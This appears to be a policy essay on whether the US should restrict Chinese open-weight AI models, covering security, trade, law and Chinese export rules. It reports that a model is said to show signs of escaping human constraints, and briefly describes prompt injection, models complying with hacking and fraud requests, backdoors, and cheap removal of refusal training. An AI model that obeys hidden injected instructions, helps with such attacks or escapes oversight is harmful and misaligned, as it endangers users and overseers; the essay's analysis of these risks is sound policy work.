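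David Sacks, who still advises the White House from outside, accused the leading closed-model labs of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed source close to the administration told Axios that the labs or their allies propose a ban on open-source models every three to five months. Anthropic denies ever advocating one.

In his July statement of Anthropic's position, Amodei explains why a ban would not address his main fears. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than America's and use them for military domination or repression. Whether American businesses use Chinese open-weight models does not affect that risk, and the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army. His second fear is misuse, but he points out that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Instead of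 a ban, he asks for tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. He adds that the tests would have to be global to be effective, so China would need to take part.

Anthropic would gain from a ban, as Amodei acknowledges. Just Security suggests that the company could get much the same benefit from a crackdown on distillation, if officials used unproven allegations to shut out Chinese models while approving open models from elsewhere. A crackdown that only closed fraudulent accounts wouldn't take a model away from any legitimate American user, but one that banned models on suspicion of distillation would take away nearly all the good Chinese ones.

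OpenAI's position is less clear. It initially stayed out of the industry letter, then signed it the weekend after publication. Yet Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, a large donor to President Trump's political fund, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing" but did not directly say he opposed a ban. A company can consistently oppose a ban and still want more scrutiny of open models, since the letter rejects prohibition but accepts that open weights carry real risks. Scrutiny would also help OpenAI commercially, because it competes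 with cheap Chinese models and is preparing to go public.

OpenAI also employs Dean Ball, who drafted the White House's AI Action Plan and has made the most ambitious case against open weights. He argues that they discourage investment in frontier models, and that a world dominated by them ends in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. Stout replies that free substitutes are no threat if customers keep paying for frontier models, and that if customers stop paying, those models weren't worth the price.

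That reply is incomplete. If the free model is partly a copy, it exists only because someone paid for the original, and if all customers wait for the copy, there may be nobody to fund the next original. But this is an argument for stopping unauthorised copying, and it has much less force against an open-weight model that a company developed itself. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Ball doesn't think distillation explains K3's performance.

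CEPA, a Washington think tank, says Ball has advocated official guidance that would make Chinese models legally risky to use, but Stout presents such guidance as Ball's prediction of what the administration will do.

Bessent and Kratsios take a middle position, defending open models in general but objecting to what they call theft. Bessent also said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, although the US had no detailed safety standards for its own models at the time.

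### Would a business ban stop criminals?

There is good evidence that criminals can get help from Chinese models. In CAISI's tests, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, including webcam hijacking and romance fraud, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports these results. Its author worked on AI diplomacy at the State Department and favours restrictions.

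But a ban on business use would apply to the wrong people. Airbnb would have to stop using Qwen to answer customers, while a fraudster abroad could still download the weights.

A ban could even make things slightly worse by taking tools from defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate July's attack, and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. A ban on business use would have denied it the model. Vetted access to closed models may now fill some of this gap, but Hugging Face also wanted to keep the attack data on its own machines.

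### Hidden flaws and political bias

Security flaws are a much better reason to restrict business use of the models, because they harm the business or its customers. CAISI found Chinese models unusually vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. A company that lets such a model handle its email could leak its secrets, even if the model runs on an American server.

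The security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request touched on topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. A 20% chance of such flaws, for example, would rise to as much as 30%. The finding doesn't show that anyone planned this. It might be a side effect of training the model to avoid those topics.

There is less evidence of deliberate sabotage. Senator Tom Cotton warned the Commerce Secretary in a letter that Chinese open-weight models may contain backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off, and that audits offer only limited assurance (Cotton, 2026), but he gave no example of a backdoor. The Homeland Security order says that DeepSeek's models "may contain malware", but the evidence it gives is about flaws in the company's iPhone app, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned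 from US government agency systems*. A company that runs the weights on its own servers does not use the app. The order's main concern, that user data could reach the Chinese government, applies to DeepSeek's own service but not to a copy of the model on an American server.

The weights of Chinese models do carry political bias. Some outputs have denied the Tiananmen Square massacre and presented Beijing's territorial claims as settled fact, and CAISI found that this tendency grew with each new model. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek-R1's answers distorted facts about the Baltic states. This is a serious defect in a search engine or a school. It matters less when a delivery company uses Kimi to sort internal requests, but a ban on all business use would treat these uses the same way.

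Companies can test for many of these problems, but it isn't clear that they do. Microsoft said it had tested DeepSeek-R1 before hosting it. It now says in its documentation that models it does not sell directly, including Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and it leaves safety evaluation to the customer. A small customer has little chance of finding a flaw that Microsoft didn't look for.

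### Dependence on a rival

Critics of China fear that Beijing is using cheap models to make American companies dependent on Chinese AI. Cotton's letter supports this with the claim that nearly 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. That figure misquotes a guess by an investor whose later figures imply 16 to 24%. Even 16% would be a lot of companies.

Depending on a downloaded model is different from depending on oil or chips. China can't switch off a copy of Qwen on an American server, so a company that uses it depends on China mainly for the next version. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, or if Beijing adopted the export limits it proposed in October, Airbnb could keep its current model but would fall behind competitors with newer ones. It would then have to adapt its software to another model, which is inconvenient but rarely disastrous.

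The danger of a Chinese cut-off is greater if American suppliers of open models go out of business before it happens. A ban would protect those suppliers, but it would force users of Chinese models to switch now, as a cut-off might force them to do later. A ban would make more sense for systems that are slow to replace, such as those in power stations or weapons.

### Theft and dumping

One of the two accusations in the complaint about unfair trade is that Chinese developers copy American models without permission. The September advisory and Anthropic's account records make large-scale distillation hard to doubt, but the claim that K3 was distilled from Fable 5 is weaker. Moonshot denies it, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have contributed much to K3's training.

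The other accusation is dumping, which means selling abroad below cost and damaging the local industry. A free model is certainly priced below cost. Stout doubts that this could be predatory, because a company that prices below cost to ruin its rivals has to raise prices later to recover its losses, and nobody can raise the price of a file that people already have. Chinese developers could still profit by selling hosting or keeping later models closed, so predatory pricing is possible, but no one seems to have shown that it is happening.

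Trade law is also poorly suited to restricting downloads. Just Security suggests that an American company whose secrets were stolen should go to the International Trade Commission, which can keep infringing imports out of the country. But in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about digital models of teeth, that the commission's power over imported articles does not extend to files sent over the internet. American companies could sue in ordinary courts instead, though they may struggle to collect damages from a company in Beijing.

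A ban on business use would punish Chinese developers by taking away American customers for their paid services, but it would not stop them from distilling American models. American laboratories can do more to limit distillation by closing suspicious accounts and sharing what they learn about them, although Kyle Chan of Brookings told PBS that separating distillation from legitimate requests was like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

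### What each measure would stop

| Measure | What it would stop | What it would miss | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement ban | Use of named developers' models in agencies and on government contracts | Private use, and developers the order doesn't name | In force for DeepSeek |
| Entity List | Unlicensed exports to the developer, such as chips | Downloads by Americans | Z.ai is listed; officials have threatened others |
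| Treasury sanctions | Payments to the developer and contracts with it | Copies that need no contract | Threatened over distillation |
| Emergency order or supply-chain rule | American hosting, and traffic to Chinese servers | Private copies and foreign hosts | Discussed |
| Liability for hosts | Hosting by companies that won't accept the risk | Companies that run the models themselves | Dropped in 2025 |
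| Disclosure duty | Secret use by law-abiding businesses | Open use, and use by criminals | Discussed in November |

Under the DeepSeek order, many contractors with civilian contracts must already check whether they or their subcontractors have used DeepSeek in that work, and report any use within three business days of finding it, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). But the order names only DeepSeek, so a contractor could switch to Kimi K3, which CAISI found would attempt cyberattacks. Cotton wants the government to restrict more Chinese models and ban contractors for all agencies from using them. He notes that defence contractors write software with Cursor. A ban that broad would change what a good part of American industry buys, even though it would not formally apply to private business.

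Z.ai's case shows that an Entity List designation does little to limit downloads. The company is already listed, but Hugging Face could still use GLM-5.2, and two American coding platforms, Cursor and Windsurf, have integrated Z.ai's models. A listing may scare off cautious companies, but it does not have the effect some officials seem to expect.

Sanctions might affect Kimi K3 more than other models because of its licence. To earn money from K3, Moonshot requires any company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign an agreement before offering it. If the Treasury barred Americans from dealing with Moonshot, Amazon could not sign one. A model with a looser licence requires no agreement, so sanctions on its developer would do much less.

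The 2025 plan for host liability would have come close to a ban, because no one can guarantee that a large model is secure, wherever it comes from. Legislators could instead make hosts liable only if they skip reasonable tests. That would give Microsoft a reason to evaluate the models it now leaves its customers to evaluate themselves.

Disclosure is the mildest of these measures and would cost little for companies that know which models they use. Its effect depends on whether customers mind. Airbnb's chief executive talked openly about relying on Qwen in 2025, so publicity alone doesn't deter everyone, though a bank or a hospital might be more cautious. Businesses that buy software with a Chinese model hidden inside would first have to find out that it is there. A label identifying a model as Chinese also doesn't show customers whether that model is safe, unless someone has published test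 results.

### Can the government ban a published file?

After declaring a national emergency, the president can block many kinds of transactions with foreign countries, but there is an exemption for imports of "any information or informational materials", whatever the format. That exemption defeated parts of the 2020 TikTok restrictions. The examples in the official GovInfo text include publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news wire feeds.

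It is uncertain whether model weights belong on that list. They are information in the ordinary sense, and people can copy them as easily as a film. But people run a model to get work done, so a judge might see it as closer to a machine. The Harvard Law Review notes that the exemption, like the export rules' exception for published software, protects free access to information.

The government would have a stronger case if it restricted services instead of model files. A rule could stop Amazon from running Kimi K3 for paying customers without forbidding anyone to import a file. The Commerce Department's supply-chain programme has imposed similar restrictions twice. In June 2024 it banned antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, because Russian law can force the company to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 it banned a category of connected-car technology from any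 supplier under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction.

Both precedents concern products that keep exchanging data with their makers. Antivirus software receives constant updates and has deep access to a computer, while a Chinese model on an American server need not communicate with China. The programme also draws its authority from the emergency powers law, so a company could still argue that the exemption applies. Officials would have to define what counts as a Chinese model. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would treat a model that an American start-up has improved, or a modified version on a server in Europe.

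Even a rule that avoided the exemption could face a First Amendment challenge. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued because he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program, and a trial court agreed that the program's source code was speech. According to Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, the appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, the version only a machine reads, and the case set no binding precedent. They conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights.

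Mark and Scher want the government to restrict dangerous models, but their distinction is reasonable, because hardly anyone reads the 2.8 trillion weights in Moonshot's model to learn the company's views. A ban on a model could still burden speech, though, because researchers do study weights directly, and Mark and Scher accept that the Constitution probably protects what people write with a model's help.

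The government's stated reason would matter too. A court would probably be more sympathetic to a rule about prompt injection than to one aimed at models that repeat Beijing's view of Taiwan. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. Political bias is one of the best-documented faults of Chinese models, but it may be the weakest legal basis for banning them.

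Congress could override the exemption with a new law, as it did in April 2024 when it required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025, relying on the danger that China would collect Americans' data. The president repeatedly suspended enforcement, and a deal then put TikTok's American business under a joint venture with majority American ownership (Wang and Lee, *The Exception That Persists*, 2026). Neither the court's reasoning nor the deal applies easily to open weights, because a model on an American server sends no data to China, and Moonshot can't sell control of a file that thousands of people already have.

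A law would be easier to defend if it covered only hosts and sensitive uses and relied on published tests. The former State Department official who proposes this in Just Security estimates that $60 million a year would pay for regular evaluations, including of Chinese models. Indecision has also been an obstacle. The official writes that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with the results, which went unpublished for months.

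## Would stronger American open-weight models resolve the dilemma?

A ban would take cheap models away from American businesses. Another response is to offer them an American model they would rather use. Hindustan Times' *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe*, an opinion piece from July 2026, calls on the US to build the world's most capable open-weight model, remove its dangerous abilities before release and make China's free models second-best. The hope is that American standards would spread if developers then built on American weights.

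American open-weight models would carry some US standards abroad. A model keeps its developer's treatment of political questions unless someone retrains it, so a school that replaced Qwen with an American model would no longer risk getting Beijing's account of Tiananmen. Trained refusals of harmful requests are much easier to remove. The federal government also has no safety standard for open models to carry abroad, because its voluntary 30-day review excludes them. Park (2026) argues in *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review* that the exclusion puts closed models at a competitive disadvantage. A laboratory could even avoid the review by publishing its model's weights.

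### The Manhattan Institute's trade

In October 2026 Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer of the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, published a plan to get more American weights released. They think developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are voluntary and one-off, so nobody can plan around the next one. The leading American laboratories don't publish even their older models, in part because they fear distillation. The plan has four steps:

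1. Congress protects laboratories from antitrust liability when they cooperate on security, including against Chinese theft and distillation.
2. A laboratory that claims this protection commits to publishing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule.
3. Independent evaluators test each version for risks, and the laboratory publishes it only if it passes.
4. Cloud companies compete to host the published models, which pushes the price towards the cost of the computing.

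The laboratories have asked Congress for this protection, so they presumably value it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* complains that American companies are not working together against distillation. But a company that wants to keep its weights private could decline the trade, and the companies with the best models have the most to lose by accepting it.

The timing of the releases is harder to get right. Suppose an American laboratory launches a closed model in January, and the first Chinese open-weight model to match it arrives in July. If the laboratory publishes an open version in October, developers can already download an equal or possibly better Chinese model. If it publishes in April, it offers the best open model available, but criminals get the same abilities three months sooner and defenders have three months to prepare instead of six. The Manhattan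 Institute's *New Policy Memo* accepts that laboratories have only a narrow zone in which to protect their intellectual property and still compete with Chinese models.

An early release would also undercut the security half of the bargain, because Chinese developers could distil the published model on their own machines, without fraudulent accounts or monitoring. *Position* (2025) proposes a more cautious trade-off, requiring frontier laboratories to release small "analog" models. These would give outside researchers something to study while revealing less, but they are unlikely to win many customers from Kimi.

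The plan also needs a competent evaluator. The federal testing centre is an obvious candidate, but its small budget would probably have to grow.

### Paying for open models

The government could fund open models without asking closed AI laboratories to give anything away. The Department of Energy (2026) launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative in August to produce open-weight models for scientific research, and invited companies, universities and research institutions to contribute. According to the department's *About Genesis-Science-1*, its laboratories want such models because they may need to run a model on their own systems, adapt it to a specialised field and keep one version for years. The department adds that each laboratory still has to supply its own access controls, isolated test environments and audit logs.

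The first model, Genesis-Science-1, will come from a partnership with the American company Arcee AI. According to Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026), the company has secured the compute and will train the model, while scientists at the national laboratories supply reviewed scientific material. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reported that Reflection AI, another American developer of open models, agreed in May to provide models to the national laboratories.

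These projects may be very useful to scientists, but they are too small and specialised to replace Qwen in ordinary software. Dataconomy's *DOE announces $320M for Genesis Mission AI initiative* puts the department's commitment to the whole Genesis Mission at over $320 million, and open models are one part of that mission.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to spend tens of billions of dollars paying developers whose open-weight models meet performance and safety criteria set in advance. The government would not take a stake in the companies. Some open-weight developers say they struggle to raise money because investors doubt that a free product can be profitable, and the payments would address that problem. Hedlin also wants agencies that need customised or self-hosted models to favour secure American open ones.

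Hedlin's approach gives developers a stronger reason to improve safety than the Manhattan Institute's does. Under the institute's plan, a developer gets the same legal protection whether its model barely passes the tests or does far better. Under Hedlin's, the government pays for results, so it could pay more for safeguards that survive an attack. But if the criteria covered only the model as released, taxpayers could spend billions on a model that became unsafe once somebody modified it.

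Hedlin's third idea is for closed laboratories to sell distillation rights to American open-weight developers. The laboratories could leave out answers about hacking and biology, and the resulting models might resemble Kimi K3, which is much better at general tasks than at writing exploits.

### What American developers have released

OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Meta released the small Muse Glimmer a year later, then released the 816-billion-weight Muse Spark Open on October 15, 2026. Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable open-weight model from any American company. Less than seven weeks later, Amazon (2026) released Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-weight model for programming and office work. Ergo outscored Muse Spark Open on every coding test that Amazon reported.

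| Test | Ergo | Muse Spark Open | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM-5.3 | Opus 5.5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's private software tasks | 65.4 | 28.1 | 58.6 | 44.3 | 85.3 |
| Amazon's private, very long tasks | 20.5 | 1.2 | 13.1 | 9.7 | 60.1 |
| DeepSWE (public, programming) | 74.2 | 56.6 | 77.9 | 69.5 | 71.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (public, command-line tasks) | 46.2 | 5.1 | 63.3 | 36.9 | 65.2 |
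| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (public) | 21.3 | 1.0 | 35.7 | 5.7 | 61.2 |

In Amazon's full results, Ergo beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on all three private tests and lost to it on eight of the nine public ones. Amazon drew the private tests from its own businesses, whose work its engineers know better than anyone, so these tests may be a weaker guide than private tests usually are. Artificial Analysis gives Kimi K3.1 Pro 46.6 on its index and Ergo 38, according to IBTimes Australia's *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo* (2026). That makes Ergo the second-best open model, ahead of everything from DeepSeek and Z.ai. An American company has therefore nearly caught up with the best Chinese open models, though both remain well behind the best closed models on long tasks.

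Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro now cost about the same to use. On Amazon's private software tests, Ergo averaged $1.41 per task and Kimi K3.1 Pro averaged $1.58, and Ergo took about two-thirds as long.

The licences are a bigger obstacle. A company that sells access to models needs a separate deal with Amazon to offer Ergo if its corporate group earns more than $20 million a year. Meta sets the same threshold for Muse Spark Open, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* contrasts this with DeepSeek, whose licences let any host sell access whatever its revenue. The Manhattan Institute expects competition between hosts to keep prices low, but that can't happen if the developer chooses the hosts. The institute's plan would probably need to specify the licence as well as the schedule.

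Amazon released Ergo without any antitrust protection, which suggests that the market will supply some American open models anyway. Ron Diamant, a vice president in Amazon's chips division, said no American company with Amazon's reputation was offering an open model (CNA's *Amazon unveils new open-weight AI model, faster chip at annual conference*). A free model also brings customers to Amazon's chips and cloud services. But companies with such motives can stop releasing open models when their interests change. Meta has kept its more advanced Muse Wonder closed, and its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, says the company generally doesn't publish its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons (TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

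### Less dependence, more capability to download

Good American open models would reduce dependence on China. Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's work on advanced AI, said customers were asking for American models because they were unsure about the security, regulation and future supply of foreign ones. Good American models would also make targeted restrictions less burdensome. In November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended restricting new uses of Chinese open-weight models in critical infrastructure and national security systems unless independently evaluated safeguards were in place (Anews, *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip*, 2026). A power company could accept that rule more easily if it could switch to Amazon's Ergo model.

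Open releases do less to address the lost-lead claim. They could restore America's lead in supplying the models others build on, but they don't improve the best closed models. They could also help Chinese developers catch up. Wang expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and welcomes that use, and Meta's licence allows them to train smaller models on the model's outputs. This helps them little while they have stronger open models of their own, but it would help them a lot if an American lab released the weights of a model close to the frontier.

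Ergo's successors would not settle the futility claim, however good they are, because existing copies of GLM-5.3 would remain. A criminal gains from an American release only if the new model is better at something or easier to run. Muse Spark Open is easier to run. It can run on two Mac Studio desktop computers, whereas Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* gives a minimum of four Nvidia GB300 chips for Ergo, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3. American releases could therefore move strong models onto private machines that no hosting company monitors.

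Each release may add little danger by itself, but a series of them can add a lot. OpenAI justified publishing gpt-oss partly by arguing that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. If an American developer publishes a model because a Chinese one is nearly as capable, and a Chinese developer then does the same, both can truthfully say that they added almost no danger. A fixed release schedule could speed this up, unless evaluators set an absolute limit on danger as well as comparing each model with what is already available.

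### Can safeguards survive modification?

Training an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests offers little lasting protection, because users can remove that training. Researchers did so with Meta's Llama 2 for $200, according to a study cited in Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction*. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a copy to carry out malicious tasks to see how dangerous bad actors could make it. The test was sensible, but it doesn't protect the published model, and users have since released hundreds of versions with the refusals removed. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because people can modify it, and reports that the model passed the company's own release criteria (Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026)).

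More durable methods try to remove the dangerous ability itself. Developers can leave hazardous material out of the training data, or use "unlearning", further training meant to erase selected knowledge from a finished model. They can also try to make a model tamper-resistant, for example by simulating attacks during training and adjusting the weights so that later attempts to restore the ability fail. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report that researchers have criticised both unlearning and tamper-resistant designs for weakening useful abilities or being too easy to circumvent, but think it is far too early to dismiss these methods and want more investment in them. The blogger thezvi disagrees, writing in *AI #179 Part 2* that open-weight frontier models are unsafe and "nothing can fix this".

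Dangerous knowledge is probably easier to remove from a model in some subjects than in others. Making a pathogen takes specialised knowledge that most customers never need, so a developer can remove much of it without spoiling the product. An attacker would then have to find the missing material and either train the model on it or give it to the model to read. This is a real obstacle for an amateur, though less of one for a trained biologist. Hacking ability is much harder to remove because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, which is what Ergo and Muse Spark Open are for.

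Developers can also release a model in stages. According to SmarterX, the American company Thinking Machines Lab proposes to start with a monitored service and widen access only as the evidence supports it. Staging gives testers a chance to find a dangerous ability while the developer can still withdraw the model, but it doesn't make the weights any harder to modify once they are released.

Hedlin hopes American researchers will find better methods and share them with China, as the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Sharing such methods is the main way American open models could make Chinese ones safer, but the methods would have to work and Chinese developers would have to want them.

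### Would developers choose the safer model?

Stronger American models might, if "safer" means harder for an attacker to hijack. In government tests, American models have resisted prompt injection better than Chinese ones. If Ergo does as well on such tests as earlier American models, that is a good reason to choose it over Kimi at a similar price.

It is harder to persuade users to accept refusals. The thousands of "uncensored" models on Hugging Face show that many users, not all of them criminals, prefer models that don't refuse. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports that security researchers have complained about closed models that won't discuss cybersecurity even for defensive work. Amodei regards open weights as a public good as long as they come without dangerous capabilities, but in hacking, defenders often need those same capabilities. An American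 open-weight model with its knowledge of exploits removed would have been little help to Hugging Face in July, and the company might still have turned to GLM-5.2.

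## Does China restrain its own models, and could the two countries agree on limits?

People who say "but, China" usually assume that Chinese developers will keep publishing their best models, however capable they become. This assumption fit what happened in 2025 well, but it looked weaker by autumn 2026. In October, the Chinese government proposed export controls on the country's strongest models, and by November Alibaba had launched its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights.

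### What Chinese law requires at home

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. They apply to companies that offer AI services to the public in China. According to Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation*, a provider must train on lawfully obtained data, get consent before using personal information and make an agreement with users about each side's rights. If the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the internet regulator.

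These duties apply to whoever runs the service. DeepSeek has to meet them for its chatbot in Shanghai, but an American company that runs the same weights for customers in Ohio does not. Research and internal use are also exempt. Anyone who downloads the weights usually gets the political training that helps a model pass review in China, but not the monitoring of users.

Chinese law can hold companies that host open models responsible for what users make with them. In February 2025, the Hangzhou Internet Court held the operator of an image-generation platform liable after users made pictures that infringed the copyright in Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The court did so because the operator had adapted an open-source model, offered it directly to users and profited from the results. American legislators could treat hosts in much the same way, but Chinese courts have no power over hosts in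 the United States.

### Why do Chinese developers publish weights?

Z.ai sold its flagship model as a closed product in 2024. Li Zixuan, who works on the company's product strategy, said in an interview that DeepSeek's success with R1 persuaded Z.ai's leaders that publishing a model could make the company famous and still bring in revenue from paid services. Li also thought a Chinese company had to release its models openly to enter the American market, because customers there "just don't accept your API" (the connection through which software uses a model on the developer's servers). Cheung and Wang (2026) cite the interview in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation.

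A shortage of chips gives Chinese developers another reason to release models openly, because a developer that can't both serve many customers and train its next model loses less by letting others run the current one. But ByteDance has enough users of its own and keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba's managers and engineers reportedly disagreed in January 2026 about whether to publish everything or earn more from paid access. Chinese companies could therefore close some models for commercial reasons, without any order from Beijing.

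China's government benefits when the country's developers publish their models' weights. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's compute, which put it two years behind. Chinese models trail by much less than that, and publishing them probably helps, since developers around the world improve them at no cost to China. Chinese chip makers can also adapt their products to a model whose weights they have. Ministries, banks and the armed forces can run a published model offline on secret data, without depending on a supplier that could cut them off.

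Open models also win China influence abroad. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, through which China plans to share AI with developing countries. Rich countries use the models too. When Rakuten launched Japan's largest model in March, with some government funding, its configuration files showed that it was built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor quoted by Cheung and Wang, expects countries that accept the technology to accept the standards that come with it. 陈 (2026) reported in *工信部：人工智能开源大模型全球累计下载量突破100亿次* that China's industry ministry listed more than ten billion downloads of open models among its achievements for the first half of 2026.

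All this makes a general ban on open releases unlikely, but hardly any of these benefits depend on releasing models with dangerous abilities. Rakuten doesn't need a model that can write exploits, and a ministry in a developing country doesn't need one that can help make a virus more infectious. Beijing could keep those abilities out of open models and still get most of what it gains from openness.

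### Has Beijing decided where to draw the line?

Graham Webster of Stanford thinks China has not promised to keep releasing open-weight models. Many people took Xi Jinping's July speech as such a promise because it encouraged open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi's next point was about risk and control, and that the speech ended with a call for better protection against losing control of AI. Chinese officials can stop a company from publishing weights. They allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so they presumably found the risks of those models acceptable, but they might decide differently about a later model.

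Webster doubts the common expectation among Western observers that the Communist Party will act once open models help dissidents, because reaching many people in China means using platforms that check identities and monitor what users write, with or without AI. A model that threatened Chinese computer networks seems to Webster more likely to prompt the Party to act.

Cheung and Wang think Beijing is moving towards a tiered system. At a roundtable that China's Supreme People's Court held in May, the law scholar Chen Bing proposed that developers only have to file paperwork for basic models, that frontier models face a security assessment and export controls, and that the most sensitive technology in principle stay closed. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining this approach to the public, and the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and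 Z.ai to discuss limits on their most advanced models. But Cheung and Wang acknowledge that in August the tiers were still only an idea among scholars and in state media.

The two readings are compatible, because officials can agree that there should be tiers without knowing which models belong in each. For an American hospital worried about cyberattacks, what matters is which tier each model is placed in.

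### The October export rules

On October 16 China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of exports that need a licence or are banned. The draft came two months after both analyses, and it resembles Chen's proposal.

| Tier | Chen Bing's proposal in May | The October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Basic models | Filing | No new controls on most AI technology |
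| Frontier models | Security assessment and export controls | A licence, almost automatic for open-source releases |
| Most sensitive technology | No open release, or a tightly limited one | An export ban on certain tools for writing malicious code, models trained on "core data" and agents for highly sensitive systems |

The draft requires a licence for any model that used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, has at least two trillion weights, or ranks in the global top ten. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that the compute threshold is the same as California's. No released Chinese model had reached it by October 20, and the largest had used about a fifth as much. Only four recent Chinese models had two trillion weights, including Kimi K3, and none of the four came from DeepSeek or Z.ai. The ranking test is much broader, because a top-ten place for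 efficiency or number of users may be enough. The draft could therefore require a licence for a harmless but popular model and not for an unpopular one that is good at biology.

The middle tier is much weaker than Chen's. In answers that IT之家 reproduced, the Commerce Ministry said open-source releases would get automatic licences and could generally go ahead as soon as the developer reported them. Technology that is already public would need no licence, and neither would access through an app or an API. GLM-5.3 and the other models already online would therefore remain online.

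Nobody yet knows how automatic the licences will be. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, writes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that China has no established procedure for automatic technology licences. Automatic licences for goods usually take ten working days. Colville thinks the ministries mainly want to monitor releases, but says they could later use the system to delay or block them. Thorbecke reaches a similar conclusion in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*.

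Companies have had to register before exporting any listed technology since October 16, as the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) explains. Six days later, a CCTV-affiliated account reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases, according to etnet's *玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026). The public could comment on the rest of the system until November 15. Five days later, the law firm Akin still described the scope of the controls as unsettled in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

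So far the draft supports Cheung and Wang on hacking tools and Webster on frontier models in general. Even its rules on hacking leave a large gray area. The draft would ban exports of AI that generates malicious code above certain performance thresholds and can attack critical systems, but would only require a licence for AI that helps find software flaws. A general model like GLM-5.3 does both, so officials would have to decide which rule applied.

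Chinese developers already seem to be responding to a proposed export ban. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced its Hy4 model's cyber abilities before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. These companies have other reasons for caution, including the bad publicity when criminals use their models. Independent tests would show whether further training can restore the abilities. If it can, the models may be safer only when used as released.

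### The planning agency and *Qiushi*

On November 3 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Ding and Anderson report that an official said China intended to build in security measures during development. Such standards could cover the research and internal testing that the 2023 measures leave out. For now this is only a plan, and the legislation could take years to become law.

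Two weeks later the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a stronger warning than Chinese officials usually give. In an essay whose title translates as *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival. On November 27 the journal's website republished the part about these dangers as *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026).

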